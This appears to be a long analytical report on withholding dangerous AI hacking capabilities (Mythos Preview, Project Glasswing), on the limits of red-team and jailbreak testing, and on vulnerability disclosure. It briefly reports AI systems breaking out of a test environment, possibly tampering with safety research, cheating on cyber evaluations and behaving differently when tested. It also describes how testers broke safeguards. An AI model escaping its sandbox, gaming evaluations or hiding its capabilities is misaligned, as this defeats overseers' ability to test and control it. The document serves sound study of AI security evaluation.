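How much harm withholding a capability prevents depends on what attackers can use instead, and how soon. There is little evidence, because developers have rarely tried it. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, Claude Mythos Preview was the first major language model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to have its general release delayed because its developer feared it might harm society.

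### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it to produce convincing fake news. In May it switched to a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions over several months. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that the full model came out in November, after the feared harms had not appeared.

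That could mean the delay worked, but there was probably little harm to prevent, since the concern still looked overblown years after the full release. Other developers had also produced alternatives by then. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that a staged release was much use for work that others could replicate so easily, though she thought it might set a precedent. People also couldn't do much to prepare during the nine months, because being fooled by fake news can't be patched like a software flaw.

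This doesn't make the decision foolish, because OpenAI couldn't have known in February how little would happen. For the next seven years, though, developers mostly tested their models, added safeguards and released them.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in a publicly accessible database. The draft described the new model as far ahead of any other at hacking and set out a plan to give defenders early access as "a head start". On 7 April, Anthropic confirmed that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Selected organisations could use it for defensive security work under Project Glasswing.

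The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that found it took 1,000 runs and cost about $20,000. In Linux, the model built working attacks by combining two to four vulnerabilities at a time, most of which were of little use separately. It also wrote successful exploits for part of the Firefox browser in 72% of attempts, compared with under 1% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The test covered only one of Firefox's layers of defence, and most of the successes relied on two flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, has since fixed.

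The model also raised concerns besides misuse. It had broken out of its test environment, and Understanding AI notes that ordinary users might trigger its hacking abilities by accident.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treats finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it as separate skills in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them about exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

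Mythos Preview's advantage at finding flaws is less certain. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing had also paid for much more searching. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor vulnerability, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI thinks that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

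The main ability Anthropic withheld from the public was writing exploits. Attackers need this ability more than defenders do, because defenders can often fix a flaw without an exploit.

### What defenders found and fixed

The first Glasswing partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Some of the most visible results came from Mozilla, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change partly to more capable models and partly to the developers' improved techniques for running them.

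Open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers, have fared worse. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 of them. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had reported an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

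On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported vulnerabilities of all severities and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. The share of real flaws fixed is probably somewhat higher, because some of the 3,225 reports Anthropic sent without an independent check will be false alarms, and it may miss repairs that maintainers don't announce.

### Who else got access

A small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic and that the group still had access two weeks later. The group was reportedly not using the model for cybersecurity purposes (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were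 affected. The group had access to the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency (Tech Brew, 2026).

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner organisations probably had access. He also inferred that China must already have the model. That is a guess, but the later report of suspected access by a China-linked group makes it more plausible.

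Borrowed access is a smaller failure than theft of the model's parameters, because the developer can cut off an account but cannot recall a stolen copy. Anthropic's review of misuse up to August also found no malicious hacking using Mythos models. As far as the company can tell, vetting kept this capability away from criminals, although some people it was meant to exclude did get access.

### How soon rivals caught up

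Anthropic never expected to be the only company with a model like Mythos Preview for long. In April, Logan Graham, who leads its research on dangerous capabilities, thought competitors would need six to 18 months to catch up, Pascale Davies reports in *Why Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos Preview is too dangerous*. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

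Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and matched it on several hacking tests. Epoch AI found that some of these tests used an early version of Mythos Preview and others were too easy to separate the two models. The version that Glasswing partners received was clearly better at exploits. It completed one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed that attack.

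Open-weight models are a harder problem for the prevention premise, since anyone can run them without monitoring or account checks. Several organisations have measured how far these models trail the best closed ones. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI tested the same model. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an estimate of general capability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the latest figure for hacking, from 16 October.

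| Tester | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | General capability | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up. Epoch AI's figure makes that less clear, but it comes from different tests, and the choice of test affects the result a good deal. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for.

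Security blogger rud.is (2026) considers GLM-5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, in which case vetting Mythos users would achieve little. Epoch AI's measurement suggests instead that GLM-5.3, released in August, matches the leading models of six or seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview came out. The UK institute also warns that the past lag cannot be used to predict how quickly open-weight developers will reproduce the unusually large jumps of April 2026.

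Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company had expected, and that the model more than doubled its predecessor's results on exploit tests. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company therefore withheld the parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's security controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Maintainers need two weeks on average to fix one serious vulnerability found by Mythos Preview, so a delay of that length leaves users no time to install the fix.

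Withholding a model may slow competitors down. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had built GLM-5.2 partly by distilling GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If the suspicion is right, rivals learn a good deal from models they can query freely, and they can copy much less from a model with a few hundred vetted customers.

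### The step to a guarded public version

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had developed safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos Preview. Six days later it announced "swift progress" and a wide release within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 2 June it still said it had yet to develop the necessary safeguards, and on 9 June it released Fable 5. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements how much the safeguards improved in the final weeks and how much the company's standard shifted.

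Fable 5 came out in June, nine weeks after the start of the interval in April. Software makers conventionally get about 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, so even the first maintainers Anthropic told in April still had time left when Fable 5 was released. But Fable 5's classifiers still blocked exploit writing, so the public did not get everything Anthropic had withheld. The June release therefore replaced one form of withholding with another that depended much more on the classifiers.

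### "Model 2" and models for internal use

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it called "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and said it had no plans to release it. The company did not say that the model was too dangerous, so this may not be a further case of withholding a dangerous capability. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) suggests other possible reasons, including fear of misuse and a wish not to speed up competitors.

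Restricting a model to internal use prevents the public from misusing it, but offers no protection if the model itself behaves badly. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, generating data and autonomous work. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic had already considered, in its risk report on Mythos Preview, whether a model in heavy internal use could tamper with safety research. In August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low".

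Internal use also speeds up the development of the next model, so Cappelen and colleagues' climbing argument counts against this kind of withholding.

### What the delay is worth

A delay can avert harm in two ways. Attackers cannot use a capability until they have it, and when they do get it they will find fewer targets if defenders have used the time for repairs. Suppose that a release would cause the same amount of harm in every month of the following year. Attackers could get equal help elsewhere after L months, and repairs during the delay would remove a share f of the harm from then on. Withholding would avert this share of the year's harm:

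w = (L + (12 − L) × f) / 12

If a rival takes six months to offer the same help (L) and nobody repairs anything, w is 50%. If repairs remove 30% of the later harm, w rises to 65%. If the rival takes one month and there are no repairs, w is only about 8%.

For exploit writing, the lag of open-weight models suggests an L of roughly half a year, and perhaps more because Mythos Preview was so far ahead of the trend. For finding flaws, L may have been close to zero, since earlier public models were already good at it. L was also shorter for skilled attackers than for novices, because anyone who could break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, as the UK institute's experts did, had a strong substitute by the end of April.

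The share f depends on who has to do the repairs. Mozilla made good use of the delay because it controls Firefox's code, employs people to fix it and can send updates to its users. Open-source maintainers often couldn't use the delay as well. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 fixes on Anthropic's dashboard when the project was almost five months old. The count reached 629 by early November, rising by roughly 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the reports still open, though some don't describe flaws worth fixing. More money and people would help these maintainers more than a longer delay would.

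A repair counts towards f only once it reaches users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each before Mozilla had shipped the fixes.

Strictly, f should include only the repairs that would not have happened as quickly after a public release. If a release would have given the model to many more defenders, who then fixed flaws faster than attackers could use them, f would be negative. Few people make this argument for releasing exploit writing without safeguards, but it is a serious argument for releasing the ability to find flaws. It may be why Anthropic later opened that ability to all users of Fable 5.1.

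No update can remove a biological weakness from everyone at once, so f will be small unless governments use the delay to prepare vaccines and other defences. When f is small, the value of withholding comes almost entirely from L, and a single open-weight release could end it.

### Who pays for the delay

By June Anthropic had announced places in Project Glasswing for about 200 organisations, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands would eventually need the most advanced tools. Lindner expects smaller companies to suffer most because they are least able to keep up with AI-assisted attacks. Businesses still had the publicly available Opus 4.7, however, and in three weeks they used it to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. This supports Epoch AI's view that older models could already do much of the work of finding vulnerabilities.

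Defenders shut out of the best closed models can also turn to open-weight ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

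Selective access also favours organisations that are already powerful. The launch partners included several of the world's largest companies, which could secure their products with a tool that smaller competitors lacked. Anthropic replies that flaws in such widely used software endanger everybody. It chose the June group partly on that basis, estimating that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. The group included power, water and healthcare organisations from more than 15 countries. That is a sound reason for choosing these organisations first, but one company still decides who gets access and when.

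Anthropic has commercial reasons to limit access. Understanding AI points out that the company was short of computing power in April, and that its draft announcement called the model "very expensive for us to serve". Limiting access also makes it harder for competitors to learn from the model. Anthropic's policy allows it to stop delaying a release once it has lost its lead. This fits the prevention premise, but if every developer followed such a rule, the least cautious one would determine when all the others released their models.

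Critics have gone further and called the danger itself a sales pitch. Some AI researchers dismissed the GPT-2 decision as a publicity stunt, and in April 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". The security expert Bruce Schneier, who has less of a stake, calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's analysis partly supports him on finding vulnerabilities, but its results on exploits are hard to explain as hype.

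Schneier also objects that Anthropic releases few details and asks the public to trust it. The company replies that publishing unrepaired flaws would endanger users. It does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later check the details against it. But a fingerprint can't show how serious a flaw is, and early evidence suggests that Claude rates flaws as more severe than the software's maintainers do. Garrity found that, among the vulnerabilities both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity classes and the maintainers put 51.3% there.

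## What supervised adversarial testing can show

A developer that releases a capable model behind safeguards relies on the discovery premise, which is that its testers have found the flaws attackers would find. This premise depends a good deal on who the testers are, how much the developer lets them see, and what anyone can conclude when they find nothing.

### Who does the testing

Developers use four main kinds of tester.

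| Testers | Access | Time and skill | Independence and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Everything, including how the safeguards work | Continuous work by people who know the system well | None, and the company decides what to publish |
| Government institute | Prototypes and unguarded versions, if the developer agrees | Months of work by specialists in AI attacks, biology and national security | No commercial stake, but needs the developer's cooperation; publishes some results |
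| Hired outsiders | Usually the ordinary interface, sometimes an unguarded version | Depends on the contract; often experts in the subject | The developer pays them and seldom discloses the details |
| Bounty hunters | Usually the ordinary interface | As long as they like; very mixed skill | Free of the company, but it sets the terms for rewards and publication |

Each kind of testing misses problems that another might catch. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (2023), Friedler, Singh and colleagues warn that a closed team of company engineers needs people who were far enough removed from building the system to notice unexpected failures. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that bounties bring in many varied reports, while expert teams are better at finding subtle flaws that require deep technical knowledge.

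Governments have few testers. The UK AI Security Institute has about 100 staff and £360 million of public money, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), while its American counterpart, CAISI, will receive about $10 million this year. The British institute has no regulatory power, and developers don't tell it how they train their models. It also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

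The non-profit FAR.AI tested GPT-5 in cooperation with OpenAI, as it recounts in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, and later independently compared four companies' models and published the ranking. Timm and colleagues first sent the companies an unredacted version of that comparison, then removed details that could help attackers before publishing it. Outsiders need less cooperation from a developer to test a public model, but they can only start once attackers also have access to it.

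### From agreement to repair

The best-documented government tests came from agreements that CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The agreements gave it access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). CAISI planned to work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes an early joint test of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024.

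The work became much more intensive in May 2025, when the British institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, internal policy documents, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also switched off account bans for them. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The teams met roughly every week through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

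The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its classifiers or correcting how it enforced its policies. Some of the reported flaws were in the product's configuration and let harmful content pass without triggering moderation. A test of the model alone could easily have missed them.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. It found two flaws that could have let a sophisticated attacker take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. At first the team thought the product's other protections made both flaws useless to attackers, and it would probably have reported them as harmless if the test had been shorter. After more analysis, the team combined the flaws with an attack on the AI itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI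 fixed the flaws within one business day.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers, and models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, so that testers could develop an attack on a weakly defended version and then refine it. It also showed them the classifiers' scores as they worked. One universal jailbreak revealed a weakness so serious that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just patching it. The tests before release missed some vulnerabilities, which the testers found only after deployment.

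These are the companies' own accounts, though the institutes support them in part. CAISI says the accounts describe concrete improvements resulting from its work. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the developers gave its testers in-depth access, but leaves it to the companies to report the results.

According to OpenAI, the British institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal attack by then required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that the company would probably have banned an ordinary attacker first. Testers who can ignore bans and read a monitor's reasoning will find some flaws that outsiders would struggle to reach, which makes a good government test more demanding than most real attacks. But the test still has to cover the right subject. The 2025 work on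 OpenAI's safeguards concentrated on biology, and in 2026 the same institute needed only six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking.

### What finding nothing proves

The 2025 tests are good evidence that skilled people with deep access find serious flaws. A release decision also depends on what the testers did not find, and here the arithmetic is less encouraging. Suppose testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate of r per hour, and that each hour's work is independent of the rest. The chance that they find nothing in T hours is

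e^(−rT)

If successful attacks occur independently at an average rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours falls to 5% when r is about 3/T. After 1,000 hours without a success, as Anthropic reported for Fable 5, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours. Attackers exactly like the testers could still expect up to about 30 successes in 10,000 hours.

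Thirty is an upper limit on the expected number, and the true figure may be zero. But a rate well below that limit could still matter. At one jailbreak per 10,000 hours, the testers would have had about a 90% chance of finding nothing, and the attackers would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one. To be 95% confident that attackers with 10,000 hours had no more than a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 584,000 hours without a success. That is 58 times the attackers' hours, and nearly 300 years of full-time work for one person.

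Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Take two hypotheses: that a fraction p of a model's answers to test prompts are harmful, or that only half as many are. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1%, a clean result on all of them cuts the odds to about a fourteenth of what they were. If p is 0.1%, the odds fall by less than a quarter. The number of prompts needed grows in proportion as failures become rarer:

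| Rate of harmful answers (p) | Clean prompts needed for 95% confidence that the rate is lower | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds of the worse hypothesis a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 921,028 |

The last column is for a regulator who starts from even odds and regards an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Kaur wrote partly to answer people who call safety tests nearly worthless. The answer is convincing for common failures, since a few hundred prompts are enough to test for them. For rare catastrophic failures, Kaur advises developers to stop building larger sets of prompts and look for other kinds of evidence.

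Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. If the rate of harmful answers were 1%, 520 prompts would produce about five, so seeing only one, like seeing none, suggests that the rate is lower. The comparison hardly matters for universal jailbreaks, because an attacker needs only one. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, makes the general point that testing can prove a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

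### Attackers who differ from the testers

Even the limit of 30 assumes that the attackers' hours are like the testers' hours and that the testers' hours are independent of one another. The testers' hours are seldom independent. Kaur counts 100 prompts from an expert as one attempt if the expert adapts each prompt to the last reply. Prompts built from the same template are also partly redundant. Under a standard correction, prompts in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, count as only about 29% as many independent prompts. If the same correction applied to the 1,000 hours, the limit would rise from 3 to about 10 per 1,000 hours, and the attackers' possible jailbreaks would rise from 30 to about 100.

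Skill can make a larger difference. In FAR.AI's comparison, 1.8% of random combinations of known techniques broke Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 46% of those an expert put together, about 26 times the rate. If attackers had the same advantage over a developer's testers, the limit of 30 would become roughly 770. But Timm and colleagues also found that the expert did best against the same models and in the same subjects as random search. A low-effort test may therefore be a fair guide to where safeguards are weak, even if it badly understates how weak they are.

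A multiplier can't correct for a technique the testers don't have. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's comparison left out such adaptive methods, so its clean result for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention. If a flaw can be reached only by a method that no tester used, even a million hours of testing without a success put no limit on how often attackers will reach it.

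The results also depend on how long testers persist. Red-teamers found one high-risk flaw in the newest version of Anthropic's classifiers, and finding it took 30 hours of work. If every tester had stopped after 20 hours, the programme would have missed it, however many testers took part.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) sets out conditions under which repeated testing would eventually cover everything. There must be a finite number of possible attacks, N. In every round, testers must have at least some fixed chance, c, of finding each attack that still works, and repairs must last. The chance that any attack still works after t rounds is then at most

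N × (1 − c)^t

With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, testers need about 990 rounds to bring the chance of having missed at least one below 5%. With a million attacks they need about 1,670, so the number of attacks matters surprisingly little. The difficulty of finding the most obscure attack matters much more. If the chance of finding each attack is 0.1% per round instead of 1%, even 1,000 attacks take about 9,900 rounds, and if testers have no chance of finding one of them, they never finish. Developers also don't keep a system fixed for that long, and each new model can bring new flaws.

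### Testing with and without safeguards

Deciding whether to release a model requires testing it both with and without its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) works through the possible combinations of results.

| Test without safeguards | Guarded model refuses dangerous requests | Guarded model often helps |
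|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but needs stronger safeguards before a more capable model follows |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe on the developer's own servers, with restrictions; unsafe with open weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

The guarded model's refusals alone do not show whether releasing its weights would be harmless or disastrous. The models in dispute in 2026 have dangerous capabilities, so the case for releasing them depends on how confident anyone can be that the safeguards will keep working. Testers may also fail to bring out everything an unguarded model can do, or fail to find a jailbreak for a guarded one.

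In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that few companies reported dangerous-capability tests both with and without safeguards. Google had published tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5 but didn't say how often it still refused. Meta described some tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests, which can make a capability look weaker than it is. OpenAI's report on o1 was the most complete. Outside evaluators mostly had access to models with safeguards. Practice has since improved, at least at Anthropic, which tested its 5.1 models with and without safeguards.

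A developer also needs both results to estimate risk. When Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that appears partway through an attack, the attacker keeps the progress already made and continues at the speed of someone using an unguarded model, so the estimate depends on the attacker's speed both before and after the jailbreak.

A model with weak or no safeguards is also useful for measuring the testers' skill. Suppose a team breaks weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. If it then fails against a new model, the odds that the safeguards are weak fall to a ninth of what they were. If it breaks strong safeguards 85% of the time, the same failure reduces the odds by only a third. Developers often have suitable models for this check, but Kaur says almost none report how the testers did. By the same reasoning, another success reveals little when a team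 breaks everything it tests. The UK institute has broken every system it has tested, so the hours it needed are more informative than its success.

### How a test can flatter a model

Some tests find little because the testers didn't try hard or weren't able to. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that some testers with little time, and crowds recruited for short sessions, kept attacking the same kind of risk because harmful answers were easy to get there, so harder subjects may have gone untested. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which is mainly about theft and sabotage, warns that organisations often give red teams too few resources or restrict what they may attack, and that commercial teams fall far short of the most capable state attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that results also vary with the team's composition and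 instructions, the number of rounds, and the model's access to tools.

Testers' effort is also hard to measure. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) estimated that testers spent between 3,241 and 7,417 hours on an early version of Anthropic's classifiers. The range is wide partly because the testers reported their own hours and may have exaggerated. Any limit calculated from that total is uncertain by a factor of more than two. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to report when and why they stopped, and to keep records of failed attempts. It also recommends that if an attack gets five tries at each request, researchers send the unchanged request five times for comparison, since some requests succeed without any attack.

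Scoring can also be wrong. FAR.AI's automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that people identified in a sample, but counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. If graders missed successes at that rate in a test that recorded none, the upper limit on the success rate would rise from 3 to about 4 per 1,000. This correction is small compared with the effect of a more skilled attacker.

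A model that recognises a test is a bigger problem. It may refuse more often than it would in ordinary use, or hide how capable it is. More prompts do not help much, because the model may have adopted one way of behaving for the whole test. Checking the testers against a reference model doesn't solve this either if the reference model behaves normally and the new one does not. The British institute is studying whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, a related problem that makes scores harder to interpret as a measure of skill.

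This problem mainly affects the parts of a test that depend on the model's own behaviour. A separate classifier has less opportunity to behave differently, as long as the developer runs the same version in the test and the product.

### Is red teaming for show?

Many of these weaknesses were apparent in 2023, when more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Participants worked in 50-minute slots on 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as successful. The event showed that guardrails were easy to break, but it could not reveal dangers nobody had thought of, because the organisers had fixed the challenges in advance. Friedler and colleagues, some of whom attended, concluded that red teaming works when everyone can agree on what counts as a flaw and somebody has the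 resources to fix it, but that it cannot serve as a seal of approval.

Feffer and colleagues made the harsher criticism that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater". They studied six exercises and found no agreement on what red teaming was for, who should do it or what companies should disclose. Only half had led to published examples of harmful behaviour. They objected to how companies and regulators talked about red teaming in public, not to the testing itself, which they thought companies might well use effectively in private. *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?* (2024) similarly observes that companies cite red teaming as proof that they act responsibly, while the public knows very little about how they do it.

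Later critics focus on what testers choose to attack. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, say that testers look for flaws in a model and neglect the products, organisations and people around it. They add that the exercise is only for show unless somebody tracks the findings and checks the fixes. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) complains that researchers ignore easier routes to the same harm, such as a web search. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, think that red-teaming research as a whole has pursued the wrong problems. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that testing favours risks that are easy to measure, matter for compliance or have caused public controversy. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that exercises stop as soon as harmful text appears, before anyone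 asks what a person could do with it.

Defenders of testing mostly accept that some testing is bad and reply that testing can be done better. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's testers, draws on experience to answer the sceptics and describes the job as imitating real attacks on complete products. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats some kinds of red teaming as measurement, which requires testers to state what quantity they are estimating and for what sort of attacker.

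The joint tests of 2025 are a better answer than either of these. They had a defined target, testers from outside the company, access to the whole product and a process for fixing each problem found, so it is hard to call them theatre. They covered only two companies and a few kinds of misuse, but a narrow test is enough to support an equally narrow claim. The objection that the testing is too narrow is strongest when a company cites such a test as evidence that a model is safe in general.

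The criticism about disclosure still stands. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from leading developers and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful answers and trials, and no information on how far the trials depended on one another. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate even the simple limit on what a clean result proves.

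## Are discovered flaws repaired before attackers use them?

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. The premise that repairs will arrive in time comes from software security, where defenders have found and fixed flaws for decades and where there is much better evidence than in AI on whether the premise holds.

### Coordinated disclosure

Most security researchers follow coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a vulnerability tells the software's maintainers privately, and everyone keeps it secret during an embargo while the maintainers write a fix, or patch. Under Anthropic's convention for Project Glasswing, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after the patch, whichever comes first. The deadline discourages maintainers from ignoring the report, and the wait after a patch gives users time to install it. When a flaw affects several companies,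 an intermediary such as the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this work since 1988, can tell them all and agree on a date.

An embargo works only if attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw before the embargo ends, and the wait after a patch helps only if they can't quickly tell from the patch what it repaired.

### Rescorla's doubt

In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether all this work made anyone safer. A patch shows attackers where the flaw is, and they can then go after everyone who has not installed it. Let C_pub be the harm they do at this stage. If attackers find the flaw first, they exploit it in secret and do some further harm, C_priv, until somebody notices and the public stage follows anyway. If p is the probability that attackers would have found the flaw by themselves, reporting it reduces the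 expected harm only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Reporting the flaw guarantees the public stage, which might otherwise never happen. If p is 10%, a report is justified only if secret attacks do more than nine times as much harm as public ones. Rescorla thought secret attacks probably did less harm than public ones, since only a few attackers know about a secret flaw and users are slow to install patches.

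Rescorla could not measure p directly, so he tested whether people found fewer flaws in a program as it aged, which would suggest that they were using up a limited supply. At best, the supply halved every two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no shrinkage at all. If the supply is practically endless, two people will rarely find the same flaw, and repairing one leaves attackers with about as many as before.

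The estimate assumes that people find flaws in random order. Rescorla conceded that some flaws are obvious enough to be found repeatedly. In a dissertation on the same question, Ozment found that people were discovering flaws in the OpenBSD operating system at a falling rate, and reported strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently find the same flaws.

### How often two people find the same flaw

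Two studies in 2017 measured rediscovery directly, with rather different results. The research organisation RAND studied a stock of vulnerabilities that their owners had kept secret. According to CyberScoop, outsiders had discovered 0.87% of a given stock after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that the dataset was small and may not have been typical.

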